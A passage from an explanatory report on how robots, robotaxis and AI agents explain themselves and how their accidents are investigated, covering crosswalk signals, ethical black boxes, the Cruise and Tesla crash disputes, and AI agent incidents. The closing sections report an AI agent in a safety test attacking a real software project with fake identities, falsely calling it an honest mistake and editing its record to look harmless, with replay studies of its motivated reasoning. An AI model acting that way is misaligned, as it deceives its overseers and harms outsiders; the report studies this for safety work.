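Earlier reviews largely agree that a vehicle should describe what it is doing and leave the decision to the pedestrian, even though pedestrians sometimes prefer instructions. One problem is that everyone in view can read an instruction. A child across the road can also see a "Walk" sign meant for a man at the kerb, and another car may be coming towards her. "Braking" is at least true for both, although the child could still take it as permission to cross.

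Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, studied the reverse situation, where one pedestrian faces several messages. In virtual reality, 45 people aged 20 to 28 crossed a road with driverless cars in two lanes. The cars had no signs, signs describing their behaviour ("Braking" or "Driving"), or signs instructing the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"). Without signs, people waited an average of 11.7 seconds before crossing.

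| Cars with signs | Signs describe the car | Signs instruct the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Near lane only | 8.9 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| Far lane only | 9.5 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| Both lanes | 15.0 seconds | 13.6 seconds |

Signs in one lane shortened the wait, but signs in both lanes made it longer than having none. When the signs in one lane gave descriptions and those in the other gave instructions, people waited about 14 seconds. Their ratings of mental workload followed the same pattern. The longer wait may reflect caution, so it isn't necessarily worse, but it suggests that a signal that works well on one test car may stop working once every car has it.

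Signs could also mislead people, mainly when a car in the far lane gave way and displayed a sign while the cars in the near lane, which the pedestrian had to cross first, were not stopping. Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if they spent unusually little time both watching the oncoming cars and waiting for them, so the measure indicates carelessness rather than collisions. Instructions misled people more often than descriptions did in these situations, but participants rated the instructions as more useful and more satisfying.

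Critics worry about that combination of popularity and error because they expect people to rely on signals too much. They also argue that pedestrians can already learn most of what they need from vehicles' movements, and that signals compete for limited attention. Supporters reply that signals can replace eye contact with a driver, clarify ambiguous movements and show that a vehicle is driving itself. Tran and colleagues conclude that a signal's usefulness depends on the place and the person. A signal may add little at an ordinary junction but help in a shared space with no clear right of way, or help a child who is less able to judge a car's speed.

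The evidence is inconclusive, partly because results vary with the method. Virtual reality studies tend to find clear benefits, while studies that use physical prototypes or a real car with a hidden driver give more mixed results. Only 14 of the publications examine malfunctions, misleading signals or excessive trust, and only ten look at places where driverless vehicles already operate.

Companies have mostly settled on simple signals. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself. The roof dome on Waymo's cars can warn other road users that someone is crossing or getting out, and can alert cyclists to an opening door. Baidu and Pony.ai appear to rely mainly on their cars' movements. Among delivery robots, Coco uses lights, flags and operating sounds, while Kiwibot and Serve Robotics add eyes or other expressive displays. Regulators have required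 at most that vehicles be visible and show their state. Singapore, for instance, requires distinctive lighting on vehicles in automated mode.

### Signals or reasons

There is a strong case for predictable movement and a plain signal in the seconds before a robot passes somebody, because there is no time to read a reason and most people won't stop for one. A bystander can also check a signal almost immediately. If a robot's left indicator flashes and it turns right, everyone nearby can see that the signal was wrong. A reason such as "obstacle ahead" is much harder to check, because the obstacle may exist only in the robot's software. The woman beside the puddle, for example, would look for a dog and find none.

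Once something has gone wrong, a signal is no longer enough. The people outside the airport toilets knew that the robot had stopped, and so did the student in Pittsburgh who was stuck in the road in a wheelchair because of a waiting delivery robot. Knowing why the robot had stopped would help the student decide what to do. If it is waiting for a crossing light, it will move in a moment, but if it has broken down, the student has to find another way off the road at once. A way to reach the remote operator would be more useful still, because the operator can move the robot.

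Once the woman with the broken wrist knows that the robot will stay put and has reached a person, she can wait for the reason. She probably should wait, since the robot's first account might repeat the mistake that caused the swerve. But waiting helps her only if she leaves with the company's name, the robot's number and someone to contact, which a label on the robot could provide. Under IEEE 7001's levels for bystanders, she would not get a reason.

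None of these field studies followed anyone whom a robot had injured or badly frightened, so this argument rests on people whom a robot had only blocked. The passers-by in Sydney give it some support, because they looked around for the person in charge even though they had no complaint and had lost nothing.

### Explaining one person's business to another

An explanation given in public can reveal private information about someone else. If the delivery robot truthfully tells a pedestrian that it is hurrying because a customer at number 14 is waiting for heart medication, everyone within earshot learns about the customer's health. The robot in the entrance hall raised a milder privacy problem. To explain whom it had greeted, it showed participants a photograph of the scene with every detected person labelled, and sometimes added that one of them had been looking at the robot. Love and colleagues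 did not save the photographs, but participants had already seen them.

Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2026), in *For You, Not for Everyone*, tested one way to limit such exposure. A small robot gave 40 people a short Japanese lesson and made rude remarks about their pronunciation and handwriting, however well they did. Another person sat about two metres away. For half the participants, the robot made the remarks aloud. For the rest, it looked around for the other person, turned its screen out of that person's view and displayed the remarks silently.

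Participants rated the second robot as much more aware of privacy (5.84 against 3.36 out of 7) and more socially competent (4.85 against 3.53). They reported less embarrassment (2.75 against 3.85), but this difference was not statistically significant. Some still felt awkward because the other person could watch them perform badly, and others found the remarks rude. Nilgar and colleagues did not check what the other person could actually hear or read. The experiment was about criticism rather than explanations, and about protecting the robot's user from a bystander.

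On a pavement, the person asking is the bystander, so turning a screen towards her would not protect the privacy of the customer at number 14. The robot could say only that it has an urgent delivery, leaving out the address and the medicine. An indicator light would reveal even less. The company could send a fuller explanation later, once it knew who was asking and had removed other people's details, but the woman would have to trust that it had removed nothing else.

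## Accident investigations, staged and real

The woman with the broken wrist has to take the company's word for what happened unless someone independent can examine what the robot recorded. Large aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958 for investigators to examine after a crash. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that robots carry a similar recorder.

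### The ethical black box

An ethical black box is a data recorder that continuously stores a robot's sensor readings and relevant parts of its internal state. The name reflects the view that operating a robot without one would be unethical.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) lists what a data recorder should store for Pepper, the humanoid robot that visitors talked to in the Paris museum. Pepper has 25 sensors and 20 motors. The recorder would keep samples from Pepper's cameras and microphones, touches on its screen, the commands to its motors, the actual positions of its joints, and everything it says or displays. It would also keep the battery level, the state of the internet connection and the robot's position in the building. Ideally, it would also store the robot's high-level decisions, the sound of each spoken command and the speech software's transcript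 of that sound. Together, the sound and transcript would have shown why Pepper said "excuse me" to a girl in Paris who had only laughed.

A recorder's memory is limited, so new records overwrite the oldest ones. A flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, but a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. If the delivery robot had a recorder that held only 30 seconds and drove on after the accident, it would overwrite its record of the swerve before reaching the next street.

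In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard and invited comments. The standard lets data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. They admit that it would be attractive for a robot to answer "why did you just do that?" from its own black box, but that this would break the rule because the robot would have to read the recorder.

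Each recorder holds one record about the robot, which must include a responsible person's name and contact details, and one about the recorder's own contents. The rest are operational records, each with the date, the time and a checksum, which is a number calculated from the record's contents. If the contents change by accident, the checksum no longer matches. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, so anyone who altered a record on purpose could calculate a new one.

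One sample record closely resembles the delivery robot's swerve. The robot is turning left to avoid something on its right, and the record contains a decision code with the reason "obstacle detected", which is a concurrent explanation. But the draft makes the reason optional, along with the decision, sensor readings, motor positions and camera images. Makers also choose what each decision code means. Some of this flexibility is sensible, since a robot without a gyroscope can't record gyroscope readings, but a recorder could meet the draft's requirements and contain little more than the time.

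The suggested recording intervals are a bigger problem for fast events. By default, the recorder would store motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds, and camera images every ten seconds or less often, especially if the robot moves slowly. The delivery robot swerved 0.4 seconds after its detection. The chance of a record falling within that time is 20 per cent for sensor data (0.4/2) and 4 per cent for a camera image (0.4/10). An investigator would therefore probably lack the image needed to replay the swerve with the reflection edited out.

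### Looking for causes without looking for blame

Winfield and colleagues take their procedure from aviation and healthcare, where investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. To find out why, they draw a graph of the events and test each link with a counterfactual.

In one invented case, an elderly woman called Rose slips while reaching for a high cupboard in her kitchen. Her care robot should raise the alarm but doesn't, and a neighbour finds her on the floor. The investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, a paramedic and the cleaner, then read 24 hours of data from the robot's black box. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall, and that it failed to call for help mainly because it kept losing its connection to the hub that links it to the sensors in Rose's home. The disinfectant that the cleaner had to use on the robot had almost certainly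 damaged its own sensors too.

The log also shows that the robot had asked aloud several times for help with the connection. Rose probably didn't understand the problem. The robot's explanation was true and could have prevented the failure, but it went to someone who couldn't act on it. The investigators recommend that the robot send such messages to a maintenance engineer through a backup connection.

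Aviation keeps this kind of inquiry separate from deciding who was at fault. Investigators of major air accidents may use what they learn only to improve safety, and nobody may use it to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Airlines and hospitals often have safety teams that follow the same principle and don't pass what they learn to line managers. They do this because a mechanic who expects to lose his job won't mention that he skipped a check, and then nobody finds out that the check is easy to skip.

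An inquiry like this would tell the woman with the broken wrist why the robot hit her and what the company should change, but she would need to go to court to recover her lost wages. The court would need its own evidence to establish fault. Winfield and Jirotka also describe the black box as essential for establishing accountability and responsibility, so they expect the same records to serve both purposes. One compromise would be to let courts see the robot's log but protect what people tell the safety investigators, since fear of punishment can keep witnesses from talking but doesn't affect what the robot records.

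There may also be nobody to investigate a robot accident. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues found no equivalent of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch for robots that work among the public. In many settings, they wrote, people could only contact the manufacturer and hope that it took the accident seriously.

### A staged accident

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident that researchers staged at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024 to test the recorder and the procedure together. The robot was an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn around the arms to help with lifting. Volunteers improvised their parts, and most knew only their own role. The two investigators arrived after the performance and knew only the type of robot involved.

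In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul is wearing the exoskeleton when he argues with his supervisor, Mike. Mike falls, hurts his back, and says Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and keeps working alone. The exoskeleton loses power, a box falls on his face, and another supervisor finds him unconscious.

The black box recorded twelve values once a second. Six concerned control of the exoskeleton: readings from sensors on both biceps and both triceps, and the two signals that activated the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day of the staged accident, an unscripted fault kept the muscle-sensor data from reaching the recorder.

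The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which was evidence in Paul's favour, but without the muscle data they had little confidence in that evidence. Even a complete log might not have shown whether he did, because a quick shove can begin and end between two readings a second apart.

The investigators had high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. At the time of the second accident, every value in the log dropped to zero, which the paper calls "clear and unambiguous evidence". But it also recommends adding a regular "heartbeat" signal, because a log full of zeros could mean that the recorder had failed rather than the robot. In the script, Paul says that the exoskeleton stopped responding, and the paramedic finds it too stiff to move his arm. This testimony makes a power failure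 much more likely than a faulty recorder, and the organisers had in fact disconnected the power.

For safety, the organisers cut power to the exoskeleton when Paul wasn't moving a box. But the investigators concluded that it had failed while he was lifting one, a detail they presumably got from the witnesses. They recommended a mechanism to keep the exoskeleton from freezing under load, a minimum distance between the wearer and co-workers, and a rule that workers must stop when told to. They also recommended an alarm for failed muscle sensors, an idea they had only because the equipment malfunctioned that day.

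Afterwards, the investigators said they had found the muscle-sensor and control data hard to understand and would have liked a tool to plot or replay it. IEEE 7001 puts such a tool at its highest level for accident investigators. The investigators also thought they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask more precise questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened.

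A staged accident lets the organisers compare the investigators' answers with the truth. They could do this for the power failure but not for the push, which the script left open. Staging an accident also exposes practical weaknesses, such as the ambiguous zeros, before anyone gets hurt. But one performance can't show how often investigators reach the right answer, and these investigators had unusual advantages. Carl Macrae, who led them, is an expert on accident investigation and had co-written the procedure they were testing. The manufacturer helped throughout, and no one risked losing a job or a lawsuit.

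### The Cruise crash, second by second

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had a great deal to lose after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. At 9.29 pm, one of its cars, with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman then began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal.

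In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, used two reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct the events that followed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the legal report, and the engineering consultants Exponent wrote the technical one. The table counts seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Seconds | Event |
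|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi is travelling at about 5.5 mph |
| −7.7 | The software predicts that she will cross its lane. The car keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic makes her stop in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. The robotaxi's camera captures the impact |
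| −2.0 | The software stops tracking her, apart from intermittent detections |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.3 | The software identifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | It sends commands to brake and steer. The car is travelling at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. The software classifies this as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
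| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves again, to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a fault mode, and the car begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

If the car had announced its reasons at 1.83 seconds, it would have said something like "side collision detected, pulling over". That explanation would have been faithful to how the software worked, because it had classified the crash as a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one. But the explanation would have been false, since the car had hit the woman with its front bumper and run over her. The software had not recognised that she was under the car, so it could not have mentioned her in any explanation.

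Even so, a camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. At 3.8 seconds, the left front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement, and the software treated this as a loss of traction. Investigators could later connect these facts because they knew what they were looking for and had weeks to investigate.

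The car could have truthfully reported the important fact that it had braked for an unidentified object that its software assumed might be a person. Koopman (2024) notes in a shorter article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, that the car requested help from remote staff but started to pull over without waiting for an answer. Koopman recommends a brief wait after any such collision. Cruise may have preferred a quick pullover because its cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic, though the published part of the technical report doesn't confirm this.

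### What Cruise's staff knew and what they told others

The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still dragging the woman. According to notes of an internal interview, one of them had seen her "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps. Another saw that the car was already pulling over. Yet they described the crash to Cruise as a minor collision, and Koopman found no explanation for this. A bystander called the emergency services about two minutes after the crash, and there is no sign that the remote staff or Cruise called them.

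Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with one of its California regulators, mainly covers what happened next. Shortly after the crash, Cruise received a 14-second video that showed both impacts but not the dragging. The police let Cruise take the car away instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of this video. A contractor at the scene had seen blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. His photographs were in a Cruise database by 2.23 am.

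News reports that night blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's managers concentrated on correcting this. At 12.16 am, the communications team drafted a line telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. The car had stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Quinn Emanuel accepts that the team didn't yet know about the dragging.

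At 3.45 am, an engineer posted a message saying that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this by the time the company began briefing officials later that day.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|
| Reporters | A video that ended before the dragging |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, followed by a discussion of the dragging |
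| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | By Cruise's account, the full video over a poor internet connection, without mentioning the dragging |
| The federal road safety regulator | No clear view of the full video in the meeting, but a copy within hours. Written reports after 1 and 10 days omitted the dragging, and one after 30 days included it |

Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. The full video lasted 45 seconds and showed nine camera views at once, with the dragging visible in one of them. City officials, who often analyse crashes, noticed the dragging and asked about it, but they had no power over robotaxis. The DMV, which did, says it learned of the dragging only later, from another agency.

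Cruise handed over the record without an interpretation, which is roughly what some of the IEEE 7001 engineers had favoured. But the people who handed it over already knew the most important fact in it and did not point it out. A record is much less useful to someone who can watch it only once, on a bad connection, than to someone who can study it for a week.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. The company later recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24 per cent of its workforce. The woman survived, and Koopman cites a report that she would receive between 8 and 12 million dollars.

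Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not show that Cruise intended to mislead them. It also found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew of the dragging on the night of the crash. Koopman points out that this finding is easy to misread, because the remote staff who watched it happen were contractors. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two remote operators only after Cruise's layoffs, and neither gave an interview. It interviewed no regulators. Koopman advises readers to accept the report's basic facts but to assume that, because Cruise paid for it, it puts the company in the best possible light.

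### "But for" the other driver

Quinn Emanuel also wrote that the accident would not have happened but for the Nissan's driver, who hit the woman first and fled. Koopman calls this "narrowly true". Several of the robotaxi's own actions also meet this "but for" test, and Koopman's timeline lets readers examine each one.

If the car had slowed down while the woman was crossing its lane, it would have been further away when the Nissan threw her back into that lane. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Instead, the car sped up by about 8 mph in those 2.6 seconds because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane by the time it arrived.

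Cruise's car would have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as the woman hit by the Nissan re-entered its lane. This criticism is weaker, because braking that soon requires an almost instant reaction, and the car took about half a second to react. Some human drivers would have braked or swerved when they saw the Nissan hit her, though Cruise's staff called the idea of predicting such a sequence an "insane hypothetical".

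If the car had stayed where it was at 1.78 seconds, it would not have dragged her. The case against the robotaxi is strong on this point, because even the technical report that Cruise commissioned says an alert human driver would have realised there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. The report found no hardware or software failure, so the fault lay in what the engineers had designed the car to do.

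Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns full responsibility for the dragging to the Nissan driver and also to the robotaxi's decision to pull over. Cruise named only the Nissan driver, a true cause that served as a justification. This explanation gave engineers nothing to fix, because robotaxi companies can't prevent other people from driving badly.

Both commissioned reports excluded safety engineering, so neither addressed the last of an investigator's three questions, how to prevent the next accident. Koopman tried to answer that question from outside the company, using a partly redacted text.

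### The Tesla crash in Florida

The Cruise dispute was about whether the company had pointed out what its records contained. In a lawsuit over an earlier crash in Florida, Tesla maintained for more than a year that it did not have the most important record.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed, but the driver has to stay alert. McGee dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and hit a parked Chevrolet. The Chevrolet struck a couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

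Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that a driver who ignored the car's audible warnings to pay attention received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until he shifted into park and back into drive. In his three months with the car, McGee collected 23 of these, one of them during the fatal drive. Benavides Leon and Angulo, as bystanders, had no way of knowing that the approaching car had already flagged its driver as inattentive.

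Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", data on what its cameras had detected and what Autopilot was doing. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data for him and said it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the computer that held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

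The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes the rest of the dispute. Benavides Leon's family sued in April 2021, and Angulo sued the following year. In May 2023, the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and for an augmented video, which overlays the car's detections and planned path on the camera images. Tesla searched its servers under the identification numbers of the car's computer and the journey, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had handed over everything it had.

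That August, the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching on the one with the snapshot to see what it held. A forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs explained that this could start automatic updates and overwrite the evidence. The two sides then agreed on terms for copying the data. In October 2024, five and a half years after the crash, a self-described hacker working for the plaintiffs opened the copy on his laptop. Within minutes, he found the snapshot data and the confirmation that Tesla had received it.

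Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had not hidden anything. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberate concealment, and a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably acted to delete the copy in its central database. The plaintiffs asked the judge to decide the case in their favour as a penalty, or at least to rule that Autopilot was defective. She found too little evidence that Tesla had acted intentionally, and ordered the company only to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

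This dispute shows how much outsiders may depend on luck to get crash data. The plaintiffs got the snapshot because the police had kept the computers for five years and someone with rare skills was willing to help. He says Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### One video, two explanations

The hacker used the recovered data to make the augmented video that the plaintiffs had wanted. It shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, the car would have covered those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The car's planned path ran straight through the spot where the couple stood.

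Both sides used the video in court. The plaintiffs argued that it proved Autopilot had not warned McGee that the road was ending, while Tesla argued that it proved he would have had time to react if he had been watching. Both claims can be true. The video shows what the car detected, but not how early an attentive driver would have noticed the signs and reflectors at the end of the road.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's scores, these percentages are shares of a whole, and they determine who pays. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports that Tesla's part was more than 42 million dollars in compensation and 200 million in punitive damages. It also notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver, and that in most states a driver with 67 per cent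 of the fault would have received nothing. The couple could recover damages because they were bystanders.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and monitored drivers better. The verdict suggests that the jury agreed, but the jurors had also heard about the missing data. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably influenced the verdict significantly. If so, part of the award reflects how Tesla behaved after the crash, and the award's size is poor evidence of how much Autopilot contributed to the crash.

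Tesla maintains that McGee alone caused the crash. In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the car was not defective, that it had given McGee extensive warnings, and that the judge should not have admitted the evidence about the data.

Few such disputes reach a verdict. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had offered to settle for 60 million dollars and Tesla refused. The company had previously won two Autopilot trials and settled at least four other cases before trial. More settlements have followed, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The latest concerned a Model S that hit a fire engine in California in 2023 with Autopilot on, killing the driver. The terms are confidential. A settlement can compensate a family quickly, but the public may never see the evidence that a trial would have revealed.

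A safety agency can publish its findings without a trial, and those findings may favour the company. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Tesla that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot. Tesla could have reached the same conclusion from its own data, but the public has more reason to believe it from an agency that wasn't defending a lawsuit.

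In February 2026, the Florida judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the regional federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, and gained several supporters that July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supports Tesla, and its *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as still pending in August 2026. If the court orders a new trial and excludes the evidence about the data, another jury could watch the same video without learning how the plaintiffs obtained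 it.

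## Incidents with software agents

Software agents can also harm strangers, by damaging their work, data or reputation. Suppose the delivery company uses one to handle complaints. The woman with the broken wrist files a complaint, and overnight the agent deletes it.

### Logs, reasoning traces and self-accounts

The software that connects the agent's language model to the company's systems writes an action log, with entries such as "02:14, complaint 3108 deleted". This log is usually the best evidence of what happened, because the model doesn't write it, but it doesn't show why the agent took each action.

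The model may have written a reasoning trace just before acting, such as "this looks like a duplicate, so I'll remove it". The experiments with planted hints showed that such a trace can leave out something that influenced the action.

The agent gives its self-account last, when a manager asks the next morning why the complaint is gone. A language model answers by generating text that continues what it has been given, in this case the transcript of the night's work, possibly with the reasoning trace. The model might answer "I deleted it because it was a duplicate", but a different model could write the same sentence after reading the same transcript. The answer may rest entirely on what the transcript makes plausible, without any memory of what caused the deletion.

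On a long task, the model may not have the whole transcript. Models can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so the software periodically replaces earlier work with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary contains a mistake, the model's account of its actions will probably repeat it.

### The attack on a software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could break into simulated computer networks. During one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

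AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on and the usual anti-hacking safeguards off. According to the summary in *Deviant Machines* (2026), 10 of 122 runs contained 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the prompts mistakenly ruled out every intended solution, but agents with correct prompts sometimes also took unsanctioned actions. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

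The maintainer was a bystander, and the first explanation came from the agent. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems in the code, the agent called them an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct them while trying to add the malicious code again. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic later called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

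The people on the project could read the code but not the agent's reasoning. An outside developer examined the code and warned the others. They could reject the agent's false account of itself because they could check it against the code.

AISI's staff had the log and the agent's reasoning trace, which described the people under attack as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. When AISI disclosed the incident in August, it was still not sure how far the agent had taken the situation for a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If that mistake caused the attack, clearer information about who was real should prevent the next one, but it won't help if the agent would have attacked anyway.

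### Replaying the scenario with different facts

AISI tested this by replaying the scenario, and published the results in October in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and a longer paper. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe the procedure:

1. They cut the transcript just before the agent submitted the malicious code and had it compacted into a summary.
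2. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral ones.
3. They added up to 16 facts, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real.
4. They let the model carry on for up to 50 turns, while another AI system invented realistic responses to its actions. Nothing it did could reach the internet.
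5. Separately, they asked the model directly whether the attack was within the scope of the test and whether it would harm a real person.

Each model ran 25 times with each even number of added facts from 0 to 16, for a total of 225 runs.

With about four of the added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it usually stopped, though it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

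Six of the seven models in the comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Every bad argument they found favoured this conclusion, which allowed the attack to continue. In the most common one, Mythos 5 took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, though many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 also sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence of an invented world, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year.

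They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish their tasks. They had no access to Anthropic's training data, so this remains a hypothesis. If they are right, the trace resembles the rationalisations that Arnold and colleagues warned about, except that the model generated it before acting. Readers who trust a reasoning trace more than a self-account because it came first could be badly misled.

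Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as AISI's post. It examined nine runs in which Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations, including the run with the software project. Both investigations found that Mythos 5 behaved worst among the models compared and that newer Claude models did much better, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic explain these results differently.

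Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models simply recognise a test of their conduct. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3 per cent. However, the newer models' traces much more often included remarks that the model might be in such a test. A model that recognises a replay may behave differently in it than it does elsewhere.

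### The same question with different answers

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. It said the models appeared to have attacked because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

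In the most serious of these incidents, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site. Its trace repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic showed the responses the model had received from outside systems, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the trace contained a clear judgement of this kind for only about 1 per cent of the model's actions.

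The researchers then replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility in its trace rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it continued with the same kind of action in about 45 per cent of runs either way. When a line in the preceding output stated outright that the server was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

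That line worked better than AISI's 16 facts, perhaps because of where it was placed. Anthropic found that a reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90 per cent of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent after the model had taken three more turns. AISI's facts were in a summary, and the model could take up to 50 turns after reading it.

Timing affected the self-accounts as well. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems.

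| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging a possible real effect |
|---|---|
| Soon after committing to the plan | About 88% |
| Action 250 | About 15% |
| Publishing the software, around action 1,400 | Near 0% |
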